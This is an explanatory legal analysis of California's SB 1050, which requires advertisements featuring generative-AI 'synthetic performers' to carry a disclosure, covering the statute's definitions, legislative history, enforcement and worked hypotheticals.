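# "Synthetic performer" and covered advertisements under California's SB 1050

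## What the law requires and how it was passed

California Senate Bill 1050 (SB 1050) requires a notice in an audio or video advertisement when a prominent, realistic performer in it was created by generative AI and does not depict a particular real person. The statutory term for such a figure or voice is "synthetic performer". Generative AI here means a system that produces new text, images, video or audio resembling its training data. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 16 September 2026, and it adds section 17610 to the state's Business and Professions Code.

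Advertisers may still use synthetic performers, but they must label the ad in words close to "no human performer is depicted". The section partly exempts promotions for films, television programs, video games and similar works, and it does not cover ads in which AI only translates a human performer or provides accessibility features. A broadcaster or platform that only carries someone else's ad has no duty until it receives a court order against that ad.

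### The operative sentence

The core duty sits in one sentence, section 17610(b). GovBuddy's *SB 1050* (2026) reproduces the chaptered text, meaning the final wording of a California bill after it has become law. Under that text it is unlawful "to create and cause to be published" in an advertising medium an ad that "prominently includes a synthetic performer" without "a clear and conspicuous disclosure" of the fact. Most of those terms have definitions of their own in subdivision (a), and the definition of a synthetic performer has several parts. With the definitions filled in, the sentence comes down to six questions:

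1. Did someone make the figure or voice "in whole or in part using generative artificial intelligence"?
2. Does it create "the realistic impression" of a human being performing?
3. Is the apparent performer "not recognizable as any identifiable natural person"?
4. Is the message an advertisement in the section's sense, which turns on its form and on whether it is meant, or can reasonably be expected, to sell goods or services?
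5. Does the performer appear "prominently", a test that any one of three listed uses meets?
6. Did the person facing the claim both create the ad and cause its publication in an advertising medium, which is a broadcaster, platform, publisher or other body that carries audio or audiovisual ads to Californians and is able to take them down?

The law requires the label only if every answer is yes and no exemption applies. Short descriptions of the law tend to omit some of these conditions. The Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom signs new law to protect workers* (2026) describes a disclosure rule for "any video or audio advertisement that uses AI-generated performers". The statute is narrower because it excludes AI-generated performers who are recognizable as real people and those who are not prominent.

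### Copies of real people and people who never existed

A digital replica is a computer-made likeness or voice of a particular real person. In 2019, for example, a film production cast a digital replica of James Dean, who had been dead for more than sixty years. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection distinguished replicas from synthetic performers in their analysis of SB 1146, a companion bill on health care advertising. They described replicas as "digital versions of actual humans" and synthetic performers as AI-generated characters that "don't correspond to an actual human".

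California regulated replicas first because its older rules give a claim to the person whose identity is used. Section 3344 of the Civil Code lets people sue for damages when someone knowingly uses their name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness in advertising without their consent. In 2024 the legislature added two laws on replicas in entertainment. AB 2602 made contract terms on digital replicas unenforceable where they do not describe the uses clearly enough, or where the performer had no lawyer or union to represent them. AB 1836 gave the beneficiaries of dead celebrities a claim over unauthorized replicas in films and recordings. Further legislation on copying performers without their consent followed in October 2025, as TheWrap reported in *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action ‘Against AI Abuse’*.

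All of these rules protect the person copied or that person's heirs. When an AI system generates a performer from scratch, there is no such person whose likeness must be licensed or whose consent is needed. Any harm would fall on the people who watch the ad or the human actors who did not get the job, and likeness law gives neither group a claim. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1050* (2026), a staff analysis from April, identified this gap, noting that existing law addressed the artificial use of a real person's image but did not regulate an AI-generated human who matches no living person.

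One existing statute does apply to AI-made content whoever it shows. The California AI Transparency Act, which the same committee describes, covers generated images, video and audio. Its main duties fall on companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users, not on advertisers. These companies must embed a hidden mark that a detection tool can read, but they only have to offer their customers the option of a visible label. So a commercial with a generated woman may well contain hidden data about her origin but no label that viewers can see.

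### Tilly Norwood

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1050* (2026), an analysis for the hearing of 16 June, opens with Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" of 2025. It presents Norwood as the most prominent synthetic performer to date, with a social media following and appearances in multiple advertisements and videos. A company named Xicoia created the character. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘AI actor’ Tilly Norwood stirs outrage in Hollywood* (2025) describes a search for a Hollywood agent to represent Norwood in October 2025, when guilds, actors and filmmakers were already objecting. SAG-AFTRA, the American union of screen actors and broadcast performers, responded that Norwood "is not an actor" but a character generated by a computer program trained on performers' work without permission or payment. The union's statement, quoted in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA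 Refutes the Idea of ‘AI Actors’ Like Tilly Norwood*, already used the term "synthetic performer".

The committee's staff wrote that a talent agency had signed Norwood, but this looks wrong. Reports from the time record only that the character's creator, Eline van der Velden, expected a signing "in the coming months". Norwood had also not been cast in a film by the time of the hearing, and its makers announced its first feature in July 2026, according to CP24's *AI actress Tilly Norwood to star in feature film* (2026). Particle6's website, *Tilly Norwood*, now presents the character as an awareness project and calls for rules on consent, likeness, credit and disclosure.

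Norwood is also a slightly odd symbol for SB 1050, since the dispute over the character was mostly about film roles and the law concerns advertising. The Senate's analysts had used more relevant examples. In April the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1050* (2026) quoted a New York Times article on virtual influencers, invented characters whose social media accounts earn money by promoting brands. The best-known one in the article, Lil' Miquela, has 2.4 million followers, has appeared in campaigns for Calvin Klein and Prada, and earns about $73,920 a post. Lu of Magalu, the computer-generated voice of a Brazilian retailer, earns $34,320 a post.

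### The two advertising statutes behind it

SB 1050 has no enforcement system of its own. It relies on two older California statutes.

The False Advertising Law, which begins at section 17500 of the Business and Professions Code, forbids untrue or misleading statements made to sell something. It applies when the person making the statement knew, or should have known, that it was untrue or misleading. Violating the law is a misdemeanor.

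The Unfair Competition Law, a civil statute that begins at section 17200, allows suits over any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. Any violation of the False Advertising Law counts as such a practice. Public prosecutors and certain injured parties can bring these suits.

Under section 17610(f), an ad that lacks the required label violates section 17500, which is enforced through the Unfair Competition Law. The missing label is itself the violation, so no one has to show that a statement was untrue or misleading, as they would in an ordinary false advertising case. The bill's opponents wanted to change this feature most.

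### From bill to law

Senator Angelique Ashby, a Democrat from Sacramento, authored the bill, and SAG-AFTRA sponsored it. In California, a bill's author is the legislator who carries it, and its sponsor is the outside group that proposes and promotes it. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said SAG-AFTRA had helped write the language. The bill's history from LegiScan's *CA SB1050* (2026) is below, with the Governor's signature added at the end.

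| Date in 2026 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February | Ashby introduces the bill | |
| 6 April | Senate privacy committee | 7–0 |
| 21 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 13–0 |
| 14 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 7–0 |
| 28 May | Full Senate | 38–0 |
| 16 June | Assembly privacy committee | 13–2 |
| 23 June | Assembly arts and entertainment committee | 9–0 |
| 30 June | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 10–1 |
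| 13 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 12–1 |
| 31 August | Full Assembly | 66–7 |
| 31 August | Senate agrees to the Assembly's changes | 40–0 |
| 16 September | Governor signs; the bill becomes Chapter 246 | |

The votes were lopsided, but legislators amended the text on 23 April, 11 June, 13 August and 19 August. The last amendments came two days before the deadline for floor amendments. Committee analyses and news summaries from the spring or early summer therefore describe earlier versions of the bill. For example, the duty did not yet include the word "prominently" when the Assembly privacy committee considered the bill in June.

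Besides the sponsor, the Assembly committee listed five supporters: the California Federation of Labor Unions, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, Common Sense Media, the Music Artists Coalition and TechEquity Action. A May list from the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, in *SB 1050* (2026), also includes the Entertainment Union Coalition, Transparency Coalition.AI and two youth groups, GenUp and the National AI Youth Council.

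Four advertising trade groups opposed the bill outright: the American Advertising Federation, its Orange County branch, the American Association of Advertising Agencies, and the Association of National Advertisers. Six other groups opposed it unless the legislature amended it: CalBroadband, the California Broadcasters Association, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, the Motion Picture Association, and TechNet, a technology industry group. A coalition led by TechNet (2026) was still asking for changes in August, shortly before the final votes.

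Newsom signed the bill at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters in Los Angeles. Ashby said at the signing that it protects consumers and disallows AI "to replace real people". The second claim goes beyond the statute. Under subdivision (d), the section cannot be read to restrict or prohibit synthetic content, so a company may replace every human in its commercials as long as it labels the ads that require a label. The legislature's findings in the act concern only consumers and their interest in knowing when an ad uses a synthetic performer. The law can benefit actors only indirectly, if the label makes advertisers more reluctant to replace them.

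The act sets no starting date, so the default rule in the state constitution applies. Under Article IV, section 8(c), a statute from a regular session takes effect on the first 1 January after a 90-day period from its enactment (Counsel Stack, *California Constitution Article IV, § 8*). Urgency statutes take effect immediately, but SB 1050 contains no urgency clause. Ninety days from 16 September end on 15 December 2026, so the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and section 17610 does not require a label on an ad that runs in December 2026. The California Legislature's *2026 Tentative Legislative Calendar* (2026) gives the same effective date for statutes.

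### A skin-cream campaign

Suppose a cosmetics company launches a skin cream in California in January 2027. Its ad campaign consists of a video, a radio spot and a web banner, none of which carries a label.

In the video, a woman applies the cream to her face. A generative AI system produced both her and the crowd behind her. She looks like an ordinary person on camera but resembles no one a viewer could name. The narrator's voice is a digital replica, an AI clone of a well-known actor's voice. The actor licensed its use, so the older law on likenesses gives no ground for complaint.

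A generated voice that sounds human but isn't any real person's reads the radio spot. The web banner is a still picture of the woman from the video, showing only her face next to the cream's name.

The woman and the crowd are equally artificial and anonymous, but she handles the product while they only stand there. The narrator and the radio voice both deliver the sales message, but many listeners will recognize the narrator's voice, whereas the radio voice doesn't belong to a real person. The face on the banner is as realistic as it was in the video, but it doesn't move or speak.

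## Which technology brings a performer under the law

A synthetic performer must be "created in whole or in part using generative artificial intelligence". An advertiser therefore does not need to label an invented person made without generative AI, however real the person looks.

Every figure and voice in the skin-cream campaign meets this test, including the clone of the actor's voice, which the law excludes only because the voice is a real person's. Cases are harder when an ad mixes generated material with filmed people or hand-built graphics, as a lot of real advertising will.

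### What counts as generative AI

The definition in section 17610(a)(4), as GovBuddy reproduces it, requires an AI system that "can generate derived synthetic content" that "emulates the structure and characteristics of the system's training data". A footnote in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026) shows that the wording comes almost unchanged from AB 2013, a 2024 California law.

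The reference to training data does most of the work. The committee's staff contrasted generative models with conventional programs, which follow rules that programmers wrote in advance. A generative model starts as a network of adjustable connections. In training it receives an incomplete sequence of words, pixels or musical notes, predicts the next piece, and adjusts its connections when the prediction is wrong. After enough rounds it can produce new material that resembles the examples. (Many image and video generators learn by removing noise from pictures instead, but they learn from examples too, so the definition covers them.)

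A video generator can produce a video of a woman applying face cream because it was trained on many pictures of people. An artist can make a similar picture without any training data by shaping a digital head by hand and using rendering software to calculate how light falls on it.

### From "computational techniques" to generative AI

The February draft of the bill did not make this distinction. It covered any human-like figure or voice made wholly or partly with "artificial intelligence, machine learning, or computational techniques". Computational techniques include almost anything a computer does to a picture. Opponents quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026) complained in April that the phrase grouped generative AI with "long-standing production technologies". Senator Ashby agreed that month to rewrite other parts of the definition but did not change this phrase.

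TechNet's letter of 8 June, *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026), illustrated the complaint with color correction, motion stabilization and image sharpening, which all rely on algorithms and are routine in modern commercials. Because the draft also included the words "in part", even a small contribution from such a tool might have been enough to make a performer synthetic. The danger was probably smaller than TechNet implied, since the definition already excluded recognizable people, but a color-corrected extra whom no viewer could name might still have counted.

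TechNet's proposed amendment kept "computational techniques" but would have narrowed the definition by requiring a "highly-realistic" figure and deleting the word "voice". On 11 June the legislature instead replaced all three technology terms with generative AI and kept "voice". At the hearing five days later, which CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026) transcribes, TechNet's Robert Boykin thanked the bill's author for aiming it at generative AI rather than routine production tools. The technology wording then stayed the same until the Governor signed the bill. New York's law, by contrast, also covers performers made with "a software algorithm".

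### Lil' Miquela and conventional computer graphics

The June amendment removed color correction from the bill's coverage, along with every figure that artists build entirely with conventional computer graphics, no matter how convincing the result.

The Senate's analysts used Lil' Miquela, a virtual influencer, to illustrate the problem. The Los Angeles studio Brud launched her in 2016 as a computer-graphics character, years before anyone could generate a photorealistic person from a text prompt. The February draft would have covered the technology behind her whatever software her makers used. Under the final text, coverage depends on which tools they use, and public accounts of those tools are poor.

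The New York Times article that the Senate's analysts quoted describes Lil Miquela as one of many influencers "created through artificial intelligence". It also reports that a team at the technology company Dapper Labs now produces her images, but the quoted passage does not name the team's tools. *The AI Behind Virtual Influencer Lil Miquela*, from the trade blog Cut The SaaS, describes a mixture of 3D rendering, motion capture (recording a real person's movements) and generative adversarial networks. The last is a form of generative AI in which one network makes images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. If the blog is right, at least some pictures of her would pass the technology test. But the blog is weak evidence, and neither account establishes how the team works today.

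There may not be a single answer anyway, because the law applies to each advertisement and not to a character. If the team renders one sponsored post conventionally and generates her face with an image model for the next, only the second can require a label. A brand that hires her would have to ask how the team made each post. (Whether she looks human enough is a separate question.)

Consumers have the same interest in knowing that an apparent human performance isn't one whichever software produced the figure, so this line is hard to justify from their side. It is easier to justify on practical grounds. Senate staff wrote that generative AI has made realistic synthetic content "drastically cheaper and easier" to produce, so most new invented performers will probably come from it. Few advertisers are likely to pay for months of hand modeling just to avoid a short label.

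### Performers who are only partly generated

The words "in whole or in part" were in every version of the bill. They prevent an advertiser from evading the law by generating a performer, adding one element by hand and declaring the result human-made. The statute does not set a minimum for "in part", either as a percentage or with a word like "substantially".

**A real body with a generated face.** An actor performs the skin-cream demonstration, and an editor uses generative AI to replace her face with one that matches nobody. Generative AI has made part of the figure, the part by which viewers would normally identify her, so the ad meets the technology test even though a person made the movements. One of the statute's two model labels, "no human performer is depicted", would fit this ad poorly.

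**Real footage with a generated voice.** The definition covers a "figure, voice, or representation", so a wholly generated voice can be a synthetic performer by itself, without relying on the words "in part", even if the woman on screen is real. TechNet's proposal to delete "voice" would have excluded this ad. The translation exemption applies if the AI only translates what the woman said into another language, but not if the advertiser just prefers a different voice in the same language.

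**A human performance retouched with generative editing.** At the June hearing, Shane Gusman, speaking for SAG-AFTRA, imagined an acne-cream ad in which before-and-after pictures of a synthetic teenager showed a miraculous recovery. If the teenager were real and generative software had cleared the skin in the second picture, buyers would be misled about the cream in the same way, but SB 1050 may well not require a label.

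One reason is that viewers may still recognize the teenager, which takes the ad outside the law on other grounds. Another is that the statute covers a figure "created" with generative AI and does not mention altering one. New York's law uses "created, reproduced, or modified". California's legislators knew how to cover both creating and altering, since they wrote "created or altered" in SB 1000, which became law two weeks after SB 1050. An advertiser can therefore argue that touching up an existing person does not create a performer.

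This argument has a limit, because when a figure is only partly AI-made, the rest will often be film of a person. Removing a pimple alters a performer and replacing the face creates one, but the statute doesn't say where between them the line falls. A court could reasonably ask whether the generated part affects who the performer appears to be. That test would exclude skin smoothing and include a new face, but it isn't in the statute. The acne ad could still break the ordinary law against misleading advertising, which SB 1050 leaves intact.

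At a minimum, the generated material must be part of the performer. A filmed actor does not become synthetic because the kitchen behind them is generated or because a chatbot wrote their script.

Less direct uses of generative AI are harder to classify. An artist might ask an image generator for twenty faces, choose one and then model it by hand. None of the generated pixels would appear in the ad, but the artist arguably created the figure partly "using" generative AI. Rendering programs raise a similar difficulty, because many finish a conventionally made picture with a trained network that removes visual noise. The definition doesn't expressly rule out treating a hand-built figure as a synthetic performer because of this cleanup step, though that result would be strange.

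### Does Photoshop count?

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly privacy committee, presented SB 1050 at the June hearing on Ashby's behalf. One member asked what harm there would be if Daffy Duck endorsed a product, and Bauer-Kahan replied that the bill covered images from generative AI, "so advanced AI, so wouldn't include Photoshop".

This is right about the Photoshop of ten years ago, because adjusting contrast or painting out a stray hair by hand does not involve a system that produces content from training data. But since 2023, Photoshop has had a feature called Generative Fill. The user selects part of a picture and types a description, and an AI model fills the area with new imagery. An editor could use it to give a filmed extra a different face. The result would count as partly generated under the statute, whatever the program is called. The definition also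 does not require the AI to be "advanced".

It is more sensible to apply the definition to the feature an editor used than to the whole program. The definition depends on what a system "can" generate, and Photoshop can now generate images, so treating the whole program as the "system" would mean that an editor who only cropped a photograph had used generative AI. California courts give little weight to one legislator's understanding of a bill, so Bauer-Kahan's remark is unlikely to protect an advertiser who relies on it.

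TechNet's old examples are also partly relevant again, because some sharpening tools now add detail that the camera never recorded, and some stabilizers generate new picture at the edges of the frame. SB 1000 deals with this kind of problem by listing "minor modifications" that do not count, including sharpening, resizing, cropping, noise removal and changes to brightness, contrast or color. SB 1050 has no such list, and the one in SB 1000 applies only to its own chapter of the code. A court could use the same idea when interpreting SB 1050, but it would not have to.

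### Proving that generative AI was used

Whoever sues has to prove that generative AI helped make the performer. The advertiser usually has the best evidence: project files, prompts, software bills, and the presence or absence of a contract with an actor. A plaintiff can demand these records once a case is under way, but it is hard to know which ads to challenge in the first place. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026) quotes the Motion Picture Association's warning that a realistic figure may be difficult to identify as AI-generated. The association was arguing that broadcasters should not have to police ads, but prosecutors will have the same difficulty.

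Hidden provenance data can help by recording where a file came from and what has happened to it since. It can be stored in the file's metadata, which is easily lost, or in a watermark embedded in the picture or sound, which is harder to remove. The California AI Transparency Act, created by SB 942 in 2024, requires hidden marks of this kind. Senator Josh Becker, who carried the bill, compared the data to a "nutrition list", according to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content*.

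AB 853 postponed the start of SB 942 from 1 January to 2 August 2026 (California Legislature, *California AI Transparency Act*, 2025). SB 1000 then amended the act on 30 September 2026, with immediate effect. Under the text on CalMatters (2026), the act is no longer limited to systems with more than a million monthly users, and AI companies no longer have to offer their users a visible label. The later dates below come from AB 853, which Mayer Brown (2025) summarizes, and from a further amendment in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026).

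| Date | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Makers of generative AI systems with over a million monthly users | Embed hidden data and provide a free checking tool |
| 30 September 2026 | Makers of any generative AI system open to the public in California | The same, in the form set by SB 1000 |
| 1 January 2027 | Large online platforms | Detect provenance data, show it to users and not knowingly strip it |
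| 1 January 2027 | Sites that host generative AI systems for download | Not knowingly offer systems that leave out the disclosures |
| 1 January 2028 | Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Embed data by default in devices first produced from that date |

The platform duties begin on the same day as SB 1050. Where technically feasible, the hidden data must include the AI company, the system and its version, the date and time, and a unique identifier for the content. Since SB 1000, it must also show whether the system created the content or only altered it, which is directly relevant to the retouching cases.

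Suppose a prosecutor downloads the skin-cream video from a social network in January 2027. The platform may show which video generator made it. If it doesn't, the prosecutor can upload the video to an AI company's checking tool. Each company's tool only has to detect output from that company's own system, so the prosecutor may have to try several.

A positive result is good evidence that generative AI was used, but it may not show where in the ad. If a video combined a filmed woman with a generated crowd, the data could correctly record that AI had altered the video without showing which figures it had made. Identifying them would require the advertiser's project files.

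A negative result proves much less, because the agency might have used a private model that was never open to the public, which the act does not cover, or disabled the marking in a model it licensed. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), an AI company that discovered disabled marking before SB 1000 had to revoke the license within 96 hours. The company now has 72 hours to end the license or send the agency a formal notice, and it has no duty to look for tampering.

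Ordinary editing may also remove the metadata, and the platform duties do not apply to broadcast stations. Someone who hears the radio spot in a car has no file to check. A recording of the broadcast would lack the original metadata, so only a watermark in the sound could identify the voice as generated.

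## When a figure or voice seems human enough

To be a synthetic performer under section 17610(a)(6), a generated figure or voice must create "the realistic impression" of the "audio, audiovisual, or visual performance of a human performer". A generated cartoon otter does not meet this test. The woman in the skin-cream video easily does, because she looks and moves like a real person. The radio voice also meets it if it sounds like an ordinary announcer.

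### From "human-like" to "realistic impression"

The February draft required only that a figure or voice be "human-like". A talking mannequin, a video-game avatar and the drawn father in a cartoon breakfast ad are all human-like, but no adult would mistake them for actors. Senator Ashby described the problem more narrowly. Her statement, which the Senate Judiciary Committee reproduced in April, referred to figures that "convincingly appear, speak, move, and perform like real people", but the draft had no equivalent of "convincingly".

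The amendments of 23 April kept "human-like". According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, they also required the figure to create "the impression that the asset is engaging in" a human performer's performance. ("Asset" is production jargon for a digital element.) This requirement probably already excluded most cartoons, though people could still dispute what counted as "human-like".

TechNet wanted its "highly-realistic" wording to limit the bill to figures "convincingly indistinguishable from natural persons" and exclude those with only some resemblance to a human.

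| Version | The figure or voice | The impression it must create |
|---|---|---|
| February draft | "human-like" | None |
| 23 April amendments | "human-like" | That the "asset" is giving a human performer's performance |
| TechNet's June proposal | "highly-realistic", with voices left out | That the asset "is a natural person" performing |
| Chaptered text | No adjective | A "realistic" impression of a human performer's performance |

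The legislature accepted much of TechNet's idea, but in the final text "realistic" describes the impression instead of the figure. Under TechNet's version, which called for a "highly-realistic" figure, an advertiser could argue that its figure was too poorly made to count. Suppose the cosmetics company generates a blurry, badly lit clip of a woman that looks like phone footage from someone's bathroom. The figure has little detail, but viewers may well take the clip for a real customer's video, so it can meet the enacted test. The legislature also left out "highly", so an odd-looking finger in one frame is unlikely to keep an otherwise lifelike ad from meeting the test.

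The records conflict on when "realistic impression" entered the bill. The Assembly privacy committee's June analysis covers the version of 11 June and still gives "human-like" and a plain "impression". But the committee's chair used the phrase "realistic impression" when she described the bill five days later. The phrase also appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary of the companion bill, SB 1146, and the amendments of 11 June brought the two bills closer together. June therefore seems a little more likely than August. (SB 1146 itself stalled when the Assembly Appropriations Committee held it on 13 August, as LegiScan's *CA SB1146* (2026) records.)

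The new wording seems to have settled the dispute over the realism test. TechNet's *Floor Alert* (2026), which the coalition sent to legislators in August, objects to the definition of "prominently", to the coverage of audio ads and to private lawsuits, but not to the realism test.

The lawyers Jablon and Malouf (2026), in *New York Started It. California Looks To Be Next*, summarize the result as "a realistic but nonexistent likeness, not a stylized android". This is a good guide to pictures but less helpful for voices, because a stylized android can have a perfectly natural voice.

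### The Daffy Duck exchange

Assemblymember Carl DeMaio doubted that the bill would benefit the public. At the privacy committee's hearing on 16 June, he accepted that real people need protection against unauthorized use of their likeness, but he saw no harm in a fictitious character who impersonates nobody. He asked what the harm would be if "Daffy Duck is in a cartoon and endorses a product".

According to the CalMatters transcript, Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, replied that a synthetic performer has to create "the realistic impression of a human performer" and that Daffy Duck "would not be covered". DeMaio did not dispute this. He suggested that the bill's real purpose might be to keep actors employed, and voted against it.

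Bauer-Kahan was right about the picture, since a drawn duck does not give anyone a realistic impression of a human performer. The duck's voice is a harder case because a voice can be a synthetic performer by itself, and audiences expect an actor behind a cartoon character. If an agency draws a cartoon bear and generates an ordinary voice for it, most viewers will assume that a person recorded the lines, so the law would cover the voice but not the drawing.

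This follows from the words "human performer". The audience must get the impression that a human is performing, which is different from the impression that the character is human. DeMaio did not ask about voices, so Bauer-Kahan's answer gives little support to an advertiser whose cartoon animal speaks with a generated voice.

### Effect, not intent

An advertiser can't avoid the label by showing that it didn't intend its figure to be taken for a person. The figure must be one that "creates" that impression, and "creates" refers to the figure's effect.

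Other parts of the bill support this reading. The bill defines an advertisement as a message "intended to induce, or that is reasonably expected to induce" a purchase, so the drafters referred to intent where they wanted it to count. The February definition of a synthetic performer also referred to intent, excluding figures "intended to depict" a particular person. The April amendments replaced that clause with the language about impressions.

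The rule can also help an advertiser. If a company wants a convincing actress but generates a figure that nobody would mistake for a person, it has not created a realistic impression, however hard it tried. Intent does matter later, when a court setting a civil penalty considers how willful the violation was.

### Whose impression counts

If the test depends on how a figure or voice affects people, the definition does not specify which people. Section 17610 uses the phrase "reasonable consumer" only in its definition of a clear and conspicuous disclosure. A lawyer could argue that the legislature wanted a different standard for synthetic performers because it left the phrase out of that definition.

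It is hard to think of a sensible one, though. A specialist who checks each frame for generation errors might spot nearly every synthetic performer, so a standard based on that viewer would exempt almost everything. A standard based on the most trusting viewer, who might spot none, would cover figures that hardly anyone else finds convincing.

A court will most likely apply a reasonable consumer standard to decide whether a figure or voice seems human enough. A breach of SB 1050 counts as a violation of section 17500, and California courts generally judge ads under that section by their likely effect on reasonable consumers. The act's findings, as reproduced by GovBuddy, also refer to synthetic performers used in a way that "could reasonably be interpreted as a human performance". Findings are not binding, but courts use them to interpret unclear terms. The word "could" suggests a fairly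 low threshold, so a figure may qualify even if many viewers recognize it as synthetic.

The intended audience may matter too. Bauer-Kahan told the committee that her 11-year-old son often says during commercials, "That's AI. That's not AI," and that he is growing up without knowing what is real. In ordinary false advertising cases, courts consider an ad's target audience, so a toy ad could be judged by its effect on children. It would also make sense to consider how people see the ad, because a face that looks slightly wrong on a cinema screen may look entirely human in a phone feed.

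### Whether anyone has to be fooled

In ordinary use, "impression" can mean a belief, as when someone has the impression that a shop is closed. It can also mean an imitation, as when a comedian does an impression of a president and the audience knows the comedian is not the president.

The difference matters for performers that audiences know are artificial. Many of Lil' Miquela's followers know she is not a person. If the law requires a mistaken belief, a brand that hired her could argue that its ad needs no label because her audience is not fooled. If a lifelike imitation is sufficient, the brand must label every generated ad that shows her looking real enough and meets the law's other conditions.

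The drafting history favors imitation. The April text referred to an impression "that the asset is engaging in" a performance, which is how people talk about beliefs. The final text refers to a realistic impression "of" a performance, which fits an imitation at least as well. The legislature also declined TechNet's proposal to require a label only where the performer's use was likely to deceive a reasonable consumer about something material. (Whether ads that mislead no one should need a label is a separate policy question.)

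On the other hand, the findings describe the disclosure as a way to prevent deception, and Bauer-Kahan told DeMaio that it was meant to avoid "confusion on the part of the viewer". A violation is also a misdemeanor, and courts tend to resolve serious doubts about a crime's scope in the defendant's favor.

However, if the law required viewers to believe firmly that a performer was human, growing suspicion would gradually exempt even the most lifelike synthetic performers. At the Assembly arts committee's hearing on 23 June, Assemblymember Sharon Quirk-Silva described scrolling through her phone and feeling sure that some items were AI while wondering about others. As generated people become more common, more viewers will have such doubts.

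The better test is probably whether a reasonable viewer could take the figure, as it appears in the ad, for a human performer. Neither a well-informed fan's knowledge nor a tiny "#AI" in the caption would then change the result. If the caption could, advertisers could use a faint notice to avoid the conspicuous disclosure that the section requires.

### How well people can tell

The legislature had strong opinions on this point but little data. Senate staff wrote that generative AI can produce content that is "virtually impossible to distinguish from authentic content". Tim Friedlander, president of the National Association of Voice Actors, told the arts committee in June that audio listeners "have no idea if they're listening to a human or synthetic voice", according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Arts, Entertainment, Sports, and Tourism* (2026). He added that a national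 radio network had replaced the voice talent on more than 100 stations with AI voices.

Friedlander may well be right, but he represents people whose jobs are at stake. No witness on SB 1050 at the hearings of 16 and 23 June cited a test in which people tried to tell human performers from generated ones. The radio example shows that a broadcaster found the voices good enough to use, but not that listeners failed to notice.

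In a lawsuit, either side could commission a survey about the ad itself. The instructions to participants would affect the result. Participants told that half the clips are fake will look for flaws, which someone casually watching a commercial has no reason to do, so the survey may overstate how many ordinary viewers would notice them.

If participants were shown equal numbers of real and generated examples and identified about 50% correctly, they would be more or less guessing, which would be strong evidence of a realistic impression. A score of 80% would help the advertiser less than it seems to, because one answer in five would still be wrong and the findings require only that viewers "could reasonably" see a human performance.

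General research on AI-made faces or voices would be weaker evidence than a survey about the disputed ad. An average over hundreds of clips can hide a few that fool everyone and others that fool nobody, and it applies only to the generators the researchers tested. An ad from January 2027 may come from a much better system than those in a study from 2023 or even 2025, so older results will tend to understate how lifelike current performers are.

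The law can also cover a generated person who looks too good to be real. Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee noted that synthetic performers can have a "visual flawlessness or other hyperreal appearance" that is impossible in life, and saw this as a reason for disclosure because it can be deceptive. If the woman in the skin-cream video has no visible pores, many viewers will conclude that she has very good skin and may credit the cream.

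### Avatars, winged women and singing voices

A cartoonish spokeswoman with enormous eyes and plastic-looking skin is outside the test, at least visually. There is no clear point at which a more detailed avatar falls within it. The best question is probably whether a viewer who sees the avatar would think of an actor or an animator. The answer may depend on the shot, because a figure that is obviously animated in close-up can pass for a person at a distance.

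A photorealistic person in an impossible scene is more likely to be covered. Suppose the company generates a woman with white wings who hovers over Los Angeles and holds up a jar of the cream. Audiences will probably assume that an actress played the part, because they have spent decades watching actors on wires with digital wings. TechNet asked the legislature to exempt "clearly stylized, fantastical, or abstract" figures that make no claim about the product, but the legislature did not do so. The case for coverage weakens as the human features disappear. A photorealistic talking dog does not give the impression of a human performer on screen, although its voice might.

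Flat, mechanical text-to-speech, like that of old telephone menus, is easy to exclude because listeners can tell it is a machine. The cheerful stock voice in many online videos is a harder case. It sounds fairly human, but regular users recognize it as a feature of an app. Whether it counts depends largely on whether the law requires listeners to believe the voice is human or only requires it to sound lifelike. A single strange pause or mispronounced brand name should not be enough to exclude an otherwise natural voice, since human announcers make mistakes too.

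A generated singer in a jingle is more likely to count as a synthetic performer than a generated speaker is, because singing is plainly a performance and the definition expressly includes audio performances. Producers also apply pitch correction and other effects to real singers' voices so often that a slightly metallic sound no longer suggests the voice was generated.

A convincing computer-generated guitar solo also gives the impression that a human performer is playing. Someone could argue that the solo is a synthetic performer, because the word "representation" is broad and the text does not expressly exclude instrumental solos. A court would probably reject this argument, because the neighboring words "figure" and "voice" suggest that the law is about a person's likeness or voice.

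### A generated hand

TechNet's letter gives another difficult example, "a synthetic depiction of a human hand faithfully modeling the advertised product". The group argued that such a hand deceives nobody and should be exempt. It evidently feared that the hand would otherwise need a label, and the legislature did not add the exemption. This is only weak evidence that hands are covered, because legislators reject amendments for many reasons.

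The text can be read either way. The phrase "figure, voice, or representation" does not require a whole body. Companies pay hand models for this work, and a hand that scoops up the cream and spreads it over a wrist does what a human performer would do. Demonstrating the product is also one of the three "prominent" uses, so the legislature evidently regarded demonstration as something performers do.

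However, people do not normally call a hand a performer. The definition also refers to a human performer "who is not recognizable as any identifiable natural person", a condition that makes most sense for a face or a voice. Almost no one can recognize a stranger's hand, so the condition would exclude very few generated hands.

A moving hand that applies the cream is probably covered, because viewers will assume it belongs to a person outside the frame who is showing them how to use the product. A motionless hand beside the jar is more doubtful, because holding a pose is modeling, and it isn't clear that modeling alone is a "visual performance".

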